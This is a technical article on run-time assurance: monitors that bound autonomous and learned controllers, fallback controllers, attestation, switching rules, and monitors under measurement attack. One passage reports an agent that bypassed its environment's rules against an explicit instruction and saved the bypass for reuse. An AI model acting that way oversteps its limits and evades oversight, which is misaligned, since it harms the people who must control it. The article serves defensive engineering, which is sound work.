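# Falling back to an attested baseline when an autonomous controller exceeds its authority

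## The parts: a controller with limits, a fallback, and a check on the fallback

An autonomous controller is a program that runs a machine, or carries out a task on a computer, without a person approving each step. The most capable ones often use machine learning, and engineers often cannot verify them with the methods they use for ordinary safety software. One answer is to limit the controller's authority, monitor it as it runs, and hand control to a simpler program when the controller exceeds its limits. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists uses of this method in road vehicles, aircraft, spacecraft and robot arms. If an attacker could have tampered with the simpler program too, the system also needs a way to show that this program is still the version its engineers approved, and a way to return to normal service.

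Suppose a pump lifts water from a well into a tank above a small town. A learned program, the *primary controller*, sets the pump's speed from forecasts of demand and electricity prices. Its *authority bounds* are the limits on what it may do. For example, it must keep the water in the tank between 1 and 4 meters deep. A *monitor* reads the water level and checks whether the program has broken a bound or is about to. The *fallback controller* is a few lines of code that start the pump at 2 meters and stop it at 3. The *baseline* is the recorded set of code, configuration and data that the utility restores after trouble. *Attestation* is signed, fresh evidence of what software a machine is running. A verifier compares this evidence with a *reference value*, usually a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the approved software. The comparison ultimately depends on a *root of trust*,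 a small piece of hardware or code that everyone has to assume is correct.

The names for these parts vary. Hobbs and colleagues found the primary controller under names such as advanced, nominal, complex or experimental controller, and the fallback under names such as backup, recovery, safety or reversionary controller.

### The sequence, once through

1. Normal operation. The learned program drives the pump while the monitor compares the water level with its limits. At intervals the utility also collects attestation evidence from the machine that holds the fallback, since a check that begins only in an emergency uses up time the emergency may not leave.

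2. A bound exceeded. The program keeps pumping into a nearly full tank. The monitor ought to act before the water reaches 4 meters. An aviation standard from the standards body ASTM, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), therefore separates two lines. Crossing the outer one, the predefined bound, counts as a failure of the whole arrangement. The inner one is the trigger threshold, which for this tank might sit at 3.7 meters. In a well-designed system "exceeding the bound" means crossing the threshold.

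3. The switch. A selector that accepts input only from the monitor disconnects the learned program and connects the fallback. The ASTM standard requires exactly one source of commands at every moment, a fallback whose output is ready when the monitor selects it, and a changeover without harmful jolts.

4. Operation under the fallback. The pump stops, the level drops to 2 meters, the pump starts again. The town has water and the electricity bill goes up.

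5. Repair. Engineers look for the cause and put back the baseline. If the system has saved its state from time to time, it has *checkpoints*, and going back to one is a *rollback*. Yao and Zimmer (2020), in *Firmware Resiliency*, treat recovery as a variant of the update process, one that installs an old state. That cures tampering. It does nothing for a design fault, which the restored copy will have too.

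6. *Return of authority*. The learned program gets the pump back, in full or in steps. Hobbs and colleagues call a system unlatched if control returns as soon as the alarm condition clears, and latched if it waits for a separate release condition, such as a fixed time or an operator's decision. *GATE-DT* (2026), a design for retail and e-commerce systems, uses a ladder with four levels: no autonomous action, advice only, preapproved low-risk actions, and bounded autonomy. A serious violation can send the system straight to the bottom. It climbs one level at a time, after sustained valid evidence and a fresh check of the data that the fault touched.

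The ASTM standard also describes a case in which the fallback stays in control, either because it keeps the system safe but cannot return it to the normal region, or because the primary controller keeps misbehaving. For a pump, this is tolerable for a long time. In the worst case, the fallback cannot keep the system within its bounds, and the arrangement has failed.

If the learned program saves little, the utility should run the few lines of code all the time. Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance wherever a simple controller meets the requirements, because the extra parts cost money, can fail, and give attackers more targets.

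### What the bounds limit

A bound on single commands limits each command as it leaves the program, usually by clamping. If commands must lie between −1 and 1, the system replaces the requested value u with max(−1, min(1, u)). Clamping takes little computation and needs no knowledge of the tank. Without that knowledge, it cannot prevent a flood, because the pump can overfill the tank by running at an allowed speed for long enough.

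Command limits can also reveal tampering. In *CyFence* (2025), a security design for industrial controllers, an attacker changes one gain in a standard feedback controller. About 0.4 seconds into the run, the output leaves the range computed from the controller's mathematical model, which starts the recovery.

Permission bounds limit which actions the program may take, and on what. For example, the pump program may set a speed but may not silence an alarm or rewrite the fallback. This is the natural kind of bound for AI agents, programs in which a language model works by calling software tools. In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) grants that Progent, a system that checks every tool call against fixed rules on tool names and arguments, provides a real guarantee at the boundary it covers. But a call can be permitted even when the task is unsafe. Zabolotnii's example is an agent preparing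 a medication order from an out-of-date medication list. A permission check could allow every call it makes.

The remaining kind limits the state that the commands bring about, such as the water level or, in an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a distance of at least 30 meters between two aircraft in formation. The states that break no such limit form the *safe set*. State limits are the closest to what people care about, but they are the hardest to enforce because the monitor has to predict where the system is heading. A car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles an hour is still in the safe set, but it can no longer avoid the crash. The monitor therefore has to keep the system inside the *recoverable set*, the part of the safe set from which the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. Outside the recoverable set, *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026)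 points out, it is already too late to save the system.

Engineers can write equations that predict the next state of a tank or an aircraft, but usually no such equations exist for an agent, whose state is a mixture of files, accounts and sent messages. Zabolotnii instead uses a list of checks on the whole task (is the information fresh, is the component approved for this job, is a reviewer available), all of which must pass before the agent may act. On 124 test cases that another vendor's model wrote blind, this rule still let through 35 of the 79 injected failures because no detector existed for them. Better decision logic would not have reduced that number, since a monitor can enforce only the bounds it can measure.

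If the monitor and the learned program in a physical system read the same level sensor, a stuck sensor gives both the same wrong number. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, ask designers to analyse such common causes of failure. They also split the monitor's job into watching the environment, the learned component's health, and the component's behaviour. Their worked example uses no machine learning in the monitor, since a learned monitor might be as hard to verify as the component it watches.

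### What can take over

The simplest fallback is to stop. Whether that is safe depends on where the system ends up without commands. A heater without power cools to room temperature and stays there. An airplane in flight needs airspeed to stay up, so it comes down if nothing is flying it. Hobbs and colleagues make the same distinction. Ground vehicles, and aircraft that can land vertically, may stop somewhere safe, while a fixed-wing aircraft has to fly a safe circle and a spacecraft has to settle into a safe orbit. The pump falls between the heater and the airplane, because stopping it prevents a flood at first but later leaves the tank empty. A designer therefore has to specify which harm stopping protects against and for how long.

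Flying in a circle is an example of holding, in which the system stays in a safe state with its task unfinished. Holding looks like stopping from the outside, but it requires much more of the fallback because a working controller is needed the whole time.

Reduced service keeps the essential function going at lower quality, as the pump's start-and-stop rule does. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) gives city-scale examples. Traffic signals return to fixed-time plans in which pedestrians always get a turn, and the power grid switches to rotating cuts that spare clinics and elevators. The stated aim is to avoid an uncontrolled shutdown. Such a fallback may have to run for a long time, so Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which handle an emergency and return control as soon as they can, from reversionary controllers, which take over the remaining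 work. Reversionary controllers need far more functionality, and therefore more verification.

Handing over to a person also counts as a fallback, but only if the person is available. Zabolotnii requires that a qualified reviewer be able to finish within the deadline; otherwise the agent must hold or stop, and silence never counts as approval. There is time to phone someone about a tank that takes an hour to fill, but not about an aircraft close to the ground. Automation can also be the fallback for a person. For the automatic ground-collision avoidance system that the US Air Force has fitted to F-16 fighters, the ASTM standard classes the pilot as the unassured function and an autopilot as the recovery function.

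Restoring earlier software or data differs from the other fallbacks because it changes only the controller, not the world. Reloading the pump program, for example, does not lower the water. Similarly, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) says that rolling back an agent cannot recall effects already released to outside services. It treats whether an action is well formed, whether it is permitted and whether someone can reverse it as independent guarantees. An offsetting action, such as a refund for a payment, may help, but it can also fail. Restoration therefore usually has to be combined with one of the other fallbacks. A good checkpoint also does not determine what happens next. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) treats the choice between retrying, replanning, rolling back and stopping as a separate decision, and requires a separate permission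 before the task may continue.

A fallback may fail if its baseline covers the code but not saved data. Zabolotnii recounts a reported incident with an open-source agent system that saved skills its model had written. The agent found an interface that let it bypass the rules of its environment, used it despite an explicit instruction not to, and stored the bypass for reuse. Reinstalling the original code would have left the bypass in place because it was in the saved data.

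Designs often use several fallbacks, ordered by severity. *Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper on operations research and generative AI, proposes shrinking the set of allowed actions after a breach of a hard threshold, switching to a conservative policy after repeated breaches, and requiring a person's authorization if a high-risk state persists. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) has a similar set of fallbacks for robots, starting with a limited number of retries.

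### Three questions, and the fields that took them up

The reliability of the whole sequence depends on what the fallback must guarantee once it takes over, how anyone knows that it is intact, and when control may return to the primary controller. The literature on these three questions is scattered because the arrangement combines three kinds of engineering that developed separately.

Run-time assurance comes from control engineering and aviation. It deals mostly with what the fallback must guarantee and when control may return, and much less with tampering. In the ASTM standard, "assured" means that sufficient evidence shows an acceptable level of rigor. A fallback can meet that definition when it is approved, but an attacker can still replace it a year later.

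Trusted computing starts from that second problem. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes how one machine produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises it, and a third party decides what to do with the result. A machine that fails may lose some privileges, be taken out of service or be sent for repair. Two of the document's use cases resemble the pump case. In one, dangerous equipment accepts commands only from attested senders. In the other, a protected timer forces a reboot into a known good state when fresh attestation results stop arriving. However, a valid result only identifies the software. It doesn't show whether that software can keep a tank from overflowing.

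An alternative to attestation is to isolate the fallback. *CyFence* suggests a second controller with no connection that an attacker could use. This may well be the better choice for a pump. The paper concedes that isolation becomes harder in complex systems whose tasks need frequent updates, and those are the systems where attestation is most useful.

The method for falling back comes from recovery engineering. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), written for the US standards agency NIST, explains how to protect firmware (the low-level software a machine needs to start), detect unauthorized changes to it, and recover from them. In Regenscheid's 2017 draft, recovery is deliberately limited to firmware code and critical data, so it doesn't cover the state of whatever the machine controls.

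The evidence on the three questions varies in kind and strength. A proof covers every case in its model, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds where the real system differs much from the model. A prototype can show that the parts work together on particular hardware, and how fast. Experiments can compare recovery methods under chosen failures, but Zabolotnii states that results on synthetic cases do not establish safety in deployment. Incident reports record failures that designers had not listed, but they seldom show how often the fallback worked without being recorded.

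## What proofs require of a fallback controller

A proof about a fallback has to hold whatever the primary controller does, because nobody could verify that controller. Most such proofs build on the Simplex architecture, which began as a way to update software. In *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (1998), Seto, Krogh and colleagues wanted to let engineers change a control program safely while the system was running. The new program is the primary controller and a trusted one is the fallback. The same group applied the idea to a vapor deposition process in *The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades* (1998).

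### Why not let several complex controllers vote?

Another answer to unreliable software is diversity. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority. Sha (2001) questioned the widely held belief that this makes software robust. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on Sha's, turns the objection into arithmetic. It assumes that complex software is harder to make reliable, that the last few bugs cost far more to find than the first ones, and that every budget is finite. A formula that fits these assumptions is

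R = e^(−kCt/E)

where R is the probability of running for a time t without failure, C is the program's complexity, E is the effort spent on it and k is a constant. Three teams that share one budget get E/3 each, which triples the failure rate of every version.

If kCt/E is 0.1 for a single version with the whole budget, that version survives the mission with a probability of 90.5%. Splitting the budget equally among three versions gives each a 74.1% probability of surviving and an 83.3% probability that at least two survive, so voting among them is less reliable than using the single version. If half the budget instead goes to a complex controller and half to a fallback that is a tenth as complex, the fallback works with a probability of 98.0%, and the system stays safe at least that often if the switch is reliable.

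The slides' conclusion that diversity does not win depends on the value of kCt/E. At 0.01, a single version survives with a probability of 99.0%, three voting versions with 99.7%, and the simple fallback with 99.8%, which is only slightly better than voting. The voting figures also hold only if the versions fail independently, which is doubtful when every team works from the same specification and finds the same parts difficult.

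The case for Simplex therefore depends mostly on whether a much simpler program can do the job. It often can if the job is only to keep the system safe. In the slides' example of power steering, the driver must be able to steer even when the power fails. A mechanical link is enough for that, although it makes the wheel heavy to turn.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the method with a sorting program. An unverified fast sorter works on a list while a verified slow one waits. A small verified component lets the fast sorter rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. This component then checks that the result is in order, which takes one pass through the list. If the fast sorter is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list. The output is correct whatever the fast sorter does, and would be even if a person took its place.

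Control commands are harder to check, because often nobody can tell in advance whether a particular rudder movement is correct. Sha's solution is to check the state the command would lead to. The monitor accepts the command if the simple controller could still stabilize the system from that state, and otherwise rejects it.

The Boeing 777 is Sha's example from practice. Its flight control system has two controllers. Boeing wrote the normal controller for the 777, and it performs very well over a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747 and that had been in service for more than 25 years. While the normal controller flies the aircraft, it should stay within the range of states that the secondary controller can stabilize. The 777 also has redundant computers, which protect against hardware failures but not against software bugs,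 because copies of the same program have the same bugs.

The old control laws are simple by Sha's measure of complexity, which is how much engineers still have to check. Even a long program counts as simple if they have already verified it and can use it unchanged. The laws' twenty-five years of service are good evidence but not a proof, and that evidence applies to a new aircraft only to the extent that the new aircraft responds like the old one.

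### From safe states to recoverable states

The recoverable set is the part of the safe set in which the fallback can keep the system, so a trajectory that starts there must stay there while the fallback is in control. Control engineers call this property forward invariance. Terms vary between papers, and Hobbs and colleagues call the safe set the "constraint set" and the recoverable set the "safe set".

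The recoverable set depends on the fallback, so a car whose fallback brakes harder has a larger one. The viability kernel is the largest region that any controller could keep safe with the available actuators. A simple fallback's recoverable set usually covers only part of it.

Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, turns this into a rule for the monitor. The complex controller may act only if its command leaves the simple controller able to keep the system safe. In a Simplex prototype that balances a rod on a moving cart, this rule gives two nested regions. The complex controller may act only in the inner region, although the rod can still be saved anywhere in the outer one.

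Nobody can test every trajectory, since there are infinitely many. A Lyapunov function makes this unnecessary by assigning each state a number, V, that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. Under the fallback, V falls at every step, somewhat like the energy of a swinging pendulum with friction. A trajectory that starts in the region where V is at most 1 therefore stays there. If that whole region lies within the safe set, it is recoverable.

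A small linear system shows how this works. Let p be the position error of a machine and v its velocity, in units chosen so that both must stay between −1 and 1. With the fallback in charge, the values after one step are

p′ = 0.72p + 0.54v
v′ = −0.54p + 0.72v

If V = p² + v², the two equations give V′ = 0.81V, so V falls by 19% at every step, wherever the machine starts. The region where V is at most 1 is a circle of radius 1, which just fits inside the square of safe states.

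If the machine starts at p = 0.6 and v = 0.7, V is 0.85. One step later p has risen to 0.81, which is worse, but V has fallen to 0.69 and the machine can't leave the circle. At p = 0.9 and v = 0.9 both limits still hold, but V is 1.62. After one step p is 1.13, which breaks the limit even though the fallback worked correctly. The method is also somewhat conservative, since the machine can recover from p = 1 and v = 0.2, which is just outside the circle.

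In general V has the form xᵀPx, where x is the list of state variables and P is a matrix, and the region where V is at most 1 is an ellipsoid. Each safety limit has the form aᵀx ≤ 1. The largest value of aᵀx in the ellipsoid is the square root of aᵀP⁻¹a, so the ellipsoid fits inside the safe set exactly when aᵀP⁻¹a ≤ 1 for every limit. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) takes this result from a 1999 paper by Seto and Sha. Standard software can search for a P that meets these conditions and makes the ellipsoid as large as possible.

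This works for linear systems with linear limits. For other systems, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) say in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that there is no direct way to construct a trusted fallback and its switching rule. Yang, Islam and colleagues use barrier certificates, a related kind of function, to find the recoverable region of systems that mix continuous motion with sudden changes of mode. An engineer still has to find such a function for each system.

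### A braking car and a late switch

A car is traveling toward a wall at 10 m/s, and its fallback brakes at 5 m/s². The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 100/10 = 10 meters. If the fallback already had control, the car would be recoverable at any distance greater than 10 meters.

But the primary controller still has control, and the switch takes 0.5 seconds. In the worst case the primary controller spends that time accelerating, say at 2 m/s². The car covers 10 × 0.5 = 5 meters at its original speed, plus ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.25 meters because of the acceleration. It is now moving at 11 m/s, and stopping from that speed takes 121/10 = 12.1 meters. The total is 17.35 meters. For a speed v, a delay τ, a worst-case acceleration a and a braking rate b, the required distance is

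d = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/2b

A monitor that waits until the car is 10 meters from the wall leaves 4.75 meters for braking, and the car hits the wall at about 8.6 m/s. The switch has to begin at least 17.35 meters from the wall.

The half second has to cover everything between the measurement and the moment the brakes take hold, including any restart of the fallback. The acceleration in the formula has to be the maximum the primary controller can command, even if it rarely does so. If the engine could deliver 4 m/s², the distance would be 19.9 meters. Clamping individual commands limits how much the vehicle can accelerate during the switch, so the monitor can let the primary controller drive closer.

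### Four requirements

1. The fallback must be safe from every state in which it may receive control. This includes the states that the primary controller can reach while the switch is under way. It also includes everything that the fallback relies on. If a drone's fallback is to fly home, the charge in the battery is part of the state, because the primary controller may have used too much of it.

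2. The actuators must be strong enough to undo what the primary controller did. In the car, half a second of acceleration adds 1 m/s, and getting rid of that speed takes 2.1 meters of extra braking. The limit is easy to overlook in a Lyapunov proof. A linear fallback responds in proportion to the error, so far from the target it may demand more than the motors can deliver. Once the motors reach their limit, V may stop falling and the proof no longer applies.

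3. The fallback must recover in time. Part of this is computing time, and Sha lists timeliness among the properties that engineers have to verify. The rest is physical, since the system has to get back to its normal region before something else goes wrong.

4. The fallback must not depend on the part that failed. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the code that switches between them. Verifying the two controllers isn't enough for this if they share a computer. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009), in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, point out that errors in the operating system, the middleware or the processor can still disable a verified fallback. They design hardware and software together to cover such errors. One way to do this, which Sha also proposes, is to build the fallback directly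 into a programmable chip, where faults in the operating system cannot affect it. Shared sensors are a further dependence. Crenshaw says that Simplex could not have kept the rod balanced in the early prototype if a sensor had been faulty, and *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* deals with measurements that an attacker has falsified.

### Putting a number on the deadline

The Lyapunov argument shows that the system gets back to normal eventually, but a designer often needs to know when. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, start from the deadline and derive how fast V has to fall. Let R be the distance from the target to the farthest point from which the system may have to recover, r the distance to the nearest edge of the normal region, and N the number of steps allowed. The fraction of V that has to disappear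 at each step is then at least

α = 1 − (r/R)^(2/N)

In the two-variable example, suppose the machine starts on the edge of the circle, at a distance of 1, and the normal region is a smaller circle of radius 0.5. The fallback removes 19% of V per step, which returns the machine to the normal region in seven steps. If the deadline is five steps, the formula requires 24% per step, so the engineers need a different fallback.

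Adhikary and Dey then search for a controller that achieves this rate and has the largest possible invariant region inside the safe set. If none exists, they suggest trying other sampling periods, which changes how often the fallback corrects its course, and extending the deadline if that doesn't help. Extending the deadline is reasonable when it is a matter of preference. If the deadline is the moment a tank runs dry, it can't be extended, and the remaining choices are stronger actuators or tighter bounds on the primary controller.

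The formula can also slightly underestimate the convergence rate needed, because its derivation leaves out a constant. The usual definition of this kind of convergence includes that constant to allow the distance to the target to grow at first. The omission makes no difference here, because the region is a circle. In a long, thin ellipsoid, V can fall at the intended rate while the distance shrinks more slowly, so a designer needs a faster rate than the formula gives.

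### Checking the plan instead of the program

Some controllers work well as fallbacks although nobody can verify them, for example neural networks trained to avoid collisions. The Black-Box Simplex architecture of Mehmood and colleagues allows such a fallback by checking what it proposes each time. At every step,

- the primary controller proposes one command;
- the fallback extends it into a full plan, a sequence of commands that begins with the proposed one and is meant to end somewhere safe;
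- a decision module simulates the plan and accepts it only if the system stays safe throughout, and stays safe forever if the last command then repeats;
- if the module accepts the plan, it replaces the stored one, and if not, the stored plan remains;
- the machine carries out the first command of the stored plan and keeps the rest for the next step.

For a car, a plan might be to drive on for one more step, then steer to the roadside and stop. The proof of safety is a short induction. The system starts with a stored plan that is safe forever, and what remains of that plan after each step is also safe forever. The module replaces the stored plan only with another that is safe forever, so there is always a safe plan in storage. This holds even if both controllers are wrong or fail to respond. Control can return to the primary controller as soon as the module accepts a new plan.

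A module that rejected every plan would be just as safe but useless, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem. It states that the primary controller has full control if each of its commands leaves a safe plan available, the fallback always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan. Real fallbacks and modules at best come close to meeting these conditions, so some unnecessary interventions will remain.

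In one of their simulations, twelve robots start on a circle and cross to the opposite side. The module rejected the proposed plan ten times, and the robots still arrived, never coming closer than 1.724 units when the limit was 1.7. In another, neural networks for collision avoidance steer simulated F-16 aircraft. The networks are a compressed version of a system designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft and no decision module, two of them came within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. With the module and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the aircraft stayed at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe, but they kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart by sending them on long detours. The module allowed much more direct routes.

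Because the proof requires less of the fallback, it relies more on the decision module and its model of the world. The theorem covers every disturbance in the model. For the robots, Mehmood and colleagues computed all the positions that measurement errors or small disturbances could produce, which took about two milliseconds. For the aircraft, they simulated a single future without wind. The closest any two of the fifteen aircraft came was 1,500.5 feet, which left a margin of half a foot above the 1,500-foot minimum for anything the simulation omitted.

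Computing time is also a constraint. The flight simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft on a laptop, and the controllers made a decision every two seconds. In two seconds, one processor simulating fifteen aircraft in turn could cover only about seven seconds of flight for each, while the flight to the center of the circle takes nearly a minute. The architecture stays safe if a check is late, because the stored plan continues, but the primary controller then loses control unnecessarily. A larger group of aircraft would need faster code or more processors.

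### A fallback with less information

The fallback may also have to work without a sensor that the primary controller relied on. A delivery drone that navigates by camera and neural network may lose track of its position in unfamiliar weather. It then can't avoid trees, and landing immediately could put it on a road. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) addresses this by changing how the drone flies before anything has failed.

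A recovery region is a set of safe states in which a simple policy can keep the system using only the measurements that remain reliable. For a drone, being on the ground in an open field with the motors off is such a region. The controller uses model predictive control, in which it plans the next few seconds, carries out the first command and then plans again. Each time, it computes one plan for the task and a second that must reach a recovery region within a fixed number of steps, without the camera, for every wind disturbance and position error within stated bounds. Both plans must begin with the same command, so that if the monitor raises an alarm one step later, the drone has already carried out the first command of a valid escape plan.

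There may be several recovery regions that don't touch. In one simulation the drone had to cross a road with a field on either side. It stayed able to land in the first field, slowed down, and switched to the second field once it had found a plan to reach it. A comparison controller looked for an escape only after the camera had failed. By then no safe escape existed, so even a better emergency program could not have found one, and the drone came down on the road.

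The proof needs a feasible escape plan at the start, known bounds on disturbances, and accurate measurements from the remaining sensors at all times. It also needs the monitor to raise the alarm no later than the first step at which the position error exceeds its bound. In the drone simulations Sinha and colleagues gave the controller a perfect monitor. Real monitors miss some faults, so a second theorem covers a monitor that they calibrate on recorded failures. The probability of staying within the limits for a whole run is at least

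1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − D

where δ is the risk the designer accepts, n is the number of recorded failures and D measures how far conditions in use differ from those during calibration. With δ at 5%, 99 recorded failures and unchanged conditions, the guarantee is 94%. The designer can choose δ and collect more failures, but there is no general way to know D. If the drone moves to a city with different weather, the guarantee weakens by an unknown amount.

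### When the machine itself changes

All the regions so far come from a model of the machine, and damage can make the model wrong. If the car's brakes deliver only 2.5 m/s² instead of 5, the car needs 29.45 meters to stop with the same half-second delay. A monitor that still uses 17.35 meters will switch too late, even if the fallback's code is intact.

Wang and colleagues designed RSimplex for software faults and physical faults that happen together. It starts from the same kind of ellipsoid, calculated for an ideal machine. The fallback estimates how far the real machine departs from the ideal one and corrects for most of the difference. Wang and colleagues prove that the real trajectory then stays within a fixed distance ε of the ideal one. They shrink the ellipsoid by ε and require the switch to happen inside the smaller ellipsoid. The ideal trajectory stays in the smaller ellipsoid,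 so the real trajectory can't leave the original.

The switch occurs when the state has reached the edge of the smaller region and is moving outward, which is the usual condition, or when the estimated departure from the model is larger than an undamaged machine could produce. This estimate doesn't depend on the primary controller's commands being sensible. The monitor detected the fault within 0.2 seconds in 99.9% of 5,000 simulated runs of a simplified aircraft with different starting states and fault times.

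The guarantee covers fewer faults than the phrase "physical failures" suggests. It holds only if the designer knows in advance how much the machine's behavior can change, and if faults do not follow each other too quickly. Wang and colleagues also assume that no sensor or actuator fails, so the theory covers a damaged wheel that rolls with more friction but not the car with half its braking force. They also assume that software faults occur only in the primary controller, so the proof does not cover an attacker who has altered the fallback.

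A larger ε tolerates larger changes but leaves a smaller region in which the primary controller may act. Making the fallback react more strongly can also stretch the ellipsoid until almost nothing remains after shrinking. Wang and colleagues recover some of the lost space by using several fallbacks, each with its own region. The primary controller may act anywhere in the combined area, and when the monitor triggers, the decision logic picks a fallback whose region contains the current state. The method works for ordinary Simplex designs too, but engineers have to verify each added fallback and keep it intact.

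## What proofs say about switching over and switching back

The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. The monitor also needs a rule for switching to the fallback before the system leaves that set, and another for when to return control to the primary controller.

### The forward switching condition

A monitor usually checks the system at intervals. Let T be the control period, the time between two checks, and δ the time the changeover takes. If the system passes a check, the primary controller stays in charge until the next one, and for another δ after that even if the monitor then triggers at once. It may therefore continue only if

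Reach(x, T + δ) ⊆ R

Here x is the current state, R is the recoverable set, and Reach(x, T + δ) contains every state the system could reach in that time under any commands the primary controller might give. If any of these states is outside R, the monitor has to switch now.

Suppose the water tank's monitor checks the level every minute, the pump takes two minutes to stop, and the water rises at most 5 centimeters a minute. After a passed check, the water can rise for up to three more minutes, or 15 centimeters. With a limit of 4 meters, the trigger threshold can't be higher than 3.85 meters. A threshold of 3.7 meters leaves another 15 centimeters for errors in these figures.

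*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) builds such a rule into a programming framework for robots. Its monitor runs once every period Δ and switches to the fallback if any command could take the robot out of its safe region within 2Δ. This margin covers the wait until the next check and the time the fallback needs to gain control.

Considering every possible command is cautious, because the primary controller would never give most of them. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) checks only the proposed command, as Sha does, and lists three ways to tell whether it would take the system out of R within one step. The monitor can shrink R by the farthest the state can move in one step and trigger the switch when the state is outside the smaller region. This takes almost no computation. If the model is deterministic, the monitor can simulate the step. It can also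 compute every state reachable within the step.

### Too early or too late

The trigger must come early enough for the fallback to keep the system safe, but triggering earlier than necessary limits what the primary controller can do. If the tank's threshold were 3 meters instead of 3.85, the learned program would lose 85 centimeters of storage that it could have filled using cheap electricity.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) measured how far ahead a monitor has to predict. Their delivery robot has to stay within 1 meter of its path. They injected faults into the primary controller, such as reversed steering, and had the monitor predict the robot's position 1 to 15 control periods ahead, with each period lasting 0.05 seconds. The table gives the largest deviation from the path,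 in meters, in any configuration they tried.

| Steps ahead | Simplified model | Detailed simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 3.28 | 11.44 |
| 5 | not run | 1.22 | 2.31 |
| 10 | not run | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| 15 | not run | 0.47 | 0.68 |

One step was enough, as the theory predicts, in the simplified model that Jäger and colleagues had also used to compute the recoverable set. That model leaves out wheel slip and motor delay, and on the real robot only 15 steps kept every configuration within the limit. They found the number 15 by trial rather than deriving it from the proof, and they name a certified margin as future work.

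The margin reduces the space the robot can use. With 15 steps, the robot never used the outer 32 centimeters on either side of its path. Several fallbacks with different recoverable sets can recover some of this space. In the simplified model, two fallbacks together let the primary controller stray 0.44 meters on average before the switch, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 meters for each alone. But on the real robot, the pair was the only arrangement that still broke the limit with 10 steps.

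Software agents face the same trade-off but have no recoverable set to settle it. *GATE-DT* blocks an agent's action if the data behind it are too old. In an emulated retail system with several disruptions at once, with a limit of 0.25 seconds, 1.2% of executed actions were unsafe and the system held up 7.1% of legitimate actions. With a limit of 5 seconds, the figures were 7.5% and 0.7%. The operator has to decide how many legitimate actions to hold up to prevent one unsafe action.

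### A monitor with false measurements

The forward condition assumes that the monitor has access to the state x. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Yasser Al-Eryani analyzes what happens when an attacker controls some of the measurements in a mobile network where a learned program manages the load on each cell. The monitor has to detect when a cell is close to overload, but many of its measurements come from customers' phones, and an attacker could control some of these by buying phones.

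Suppose the tank has two level sensors and an attacker controls one of them. One sensor reads 3.0 meters and the other 4.2. The tank is either fine or overflowing, and the monitor can't determine which from the readings. With a third sensor it can, because the two that the attacker doesn't control will agree. In general, if q sensors are false, the monitor needs at least 2q + 1 sensors of the same quantity.

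Al-Eryani's condition extends this to sensors that measure different things, where the monitor combines readings over time with a model of the system. In the model,

x′ = Ax + Bu
y = Cx + a

where x′ is the next state, u the command, y the measurements and a whatever the attacker adds on at most q channels. A system is observable if its measurements over time determine its state. It is 2q-sparse observable if this remains true after the removal of any 2q channels. In symbols, for every set Γ of 2q channels,

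C₋Γ Aᵏz = 0 for all k ≥ 0 only if z = 0

where C₋Γ is C without the rows for those channels. Any other z would be a change in the state that the remaining channels never show.

The theorem concerns a monitor that takes control from the autonomous controller only after the state has left a fixed trigger region. With no measurement noise and no switching delay, this monitor keeps the system safe against every attack on q channels if and only if the system is 2q-sparse observable. If the condition holds, only one state fits the readings, so the monitor can compute that state and the usual Simplex proof applies.

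To prove that the condition is also necessary, Al-Eryani constructs two trajectories that look the same. If the condition fails, some change z shows on at most 2q channels. Split these into two halves, Γ₁ and Γ₂, with at most q channels each. Let bₖ be a harmless trajectory, and let the real one be bₖ + αAᵏz, with α large enough to break the safety limit. The attacker controls Γ₁ and subtracts the effect of z there. The monitor then receives

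- on Γ₁, the readings of the harmless trajectory;
- on Γ₂, the readings of the real one;
- on every other channel, readings that fit both.

The monitor would receive identical readings if the system were on the harmless trajectory and an attacker were adding false values on Γ₂. In either case, no more than q channels are false. A monitor that leaves the primary controller in charge on the harmless trajectory must therefore do so on the dangerous one too, however much computing power it has. The argument assumes that the primary controller can drive the system along z, which may not be possible in a network with very few actuators.

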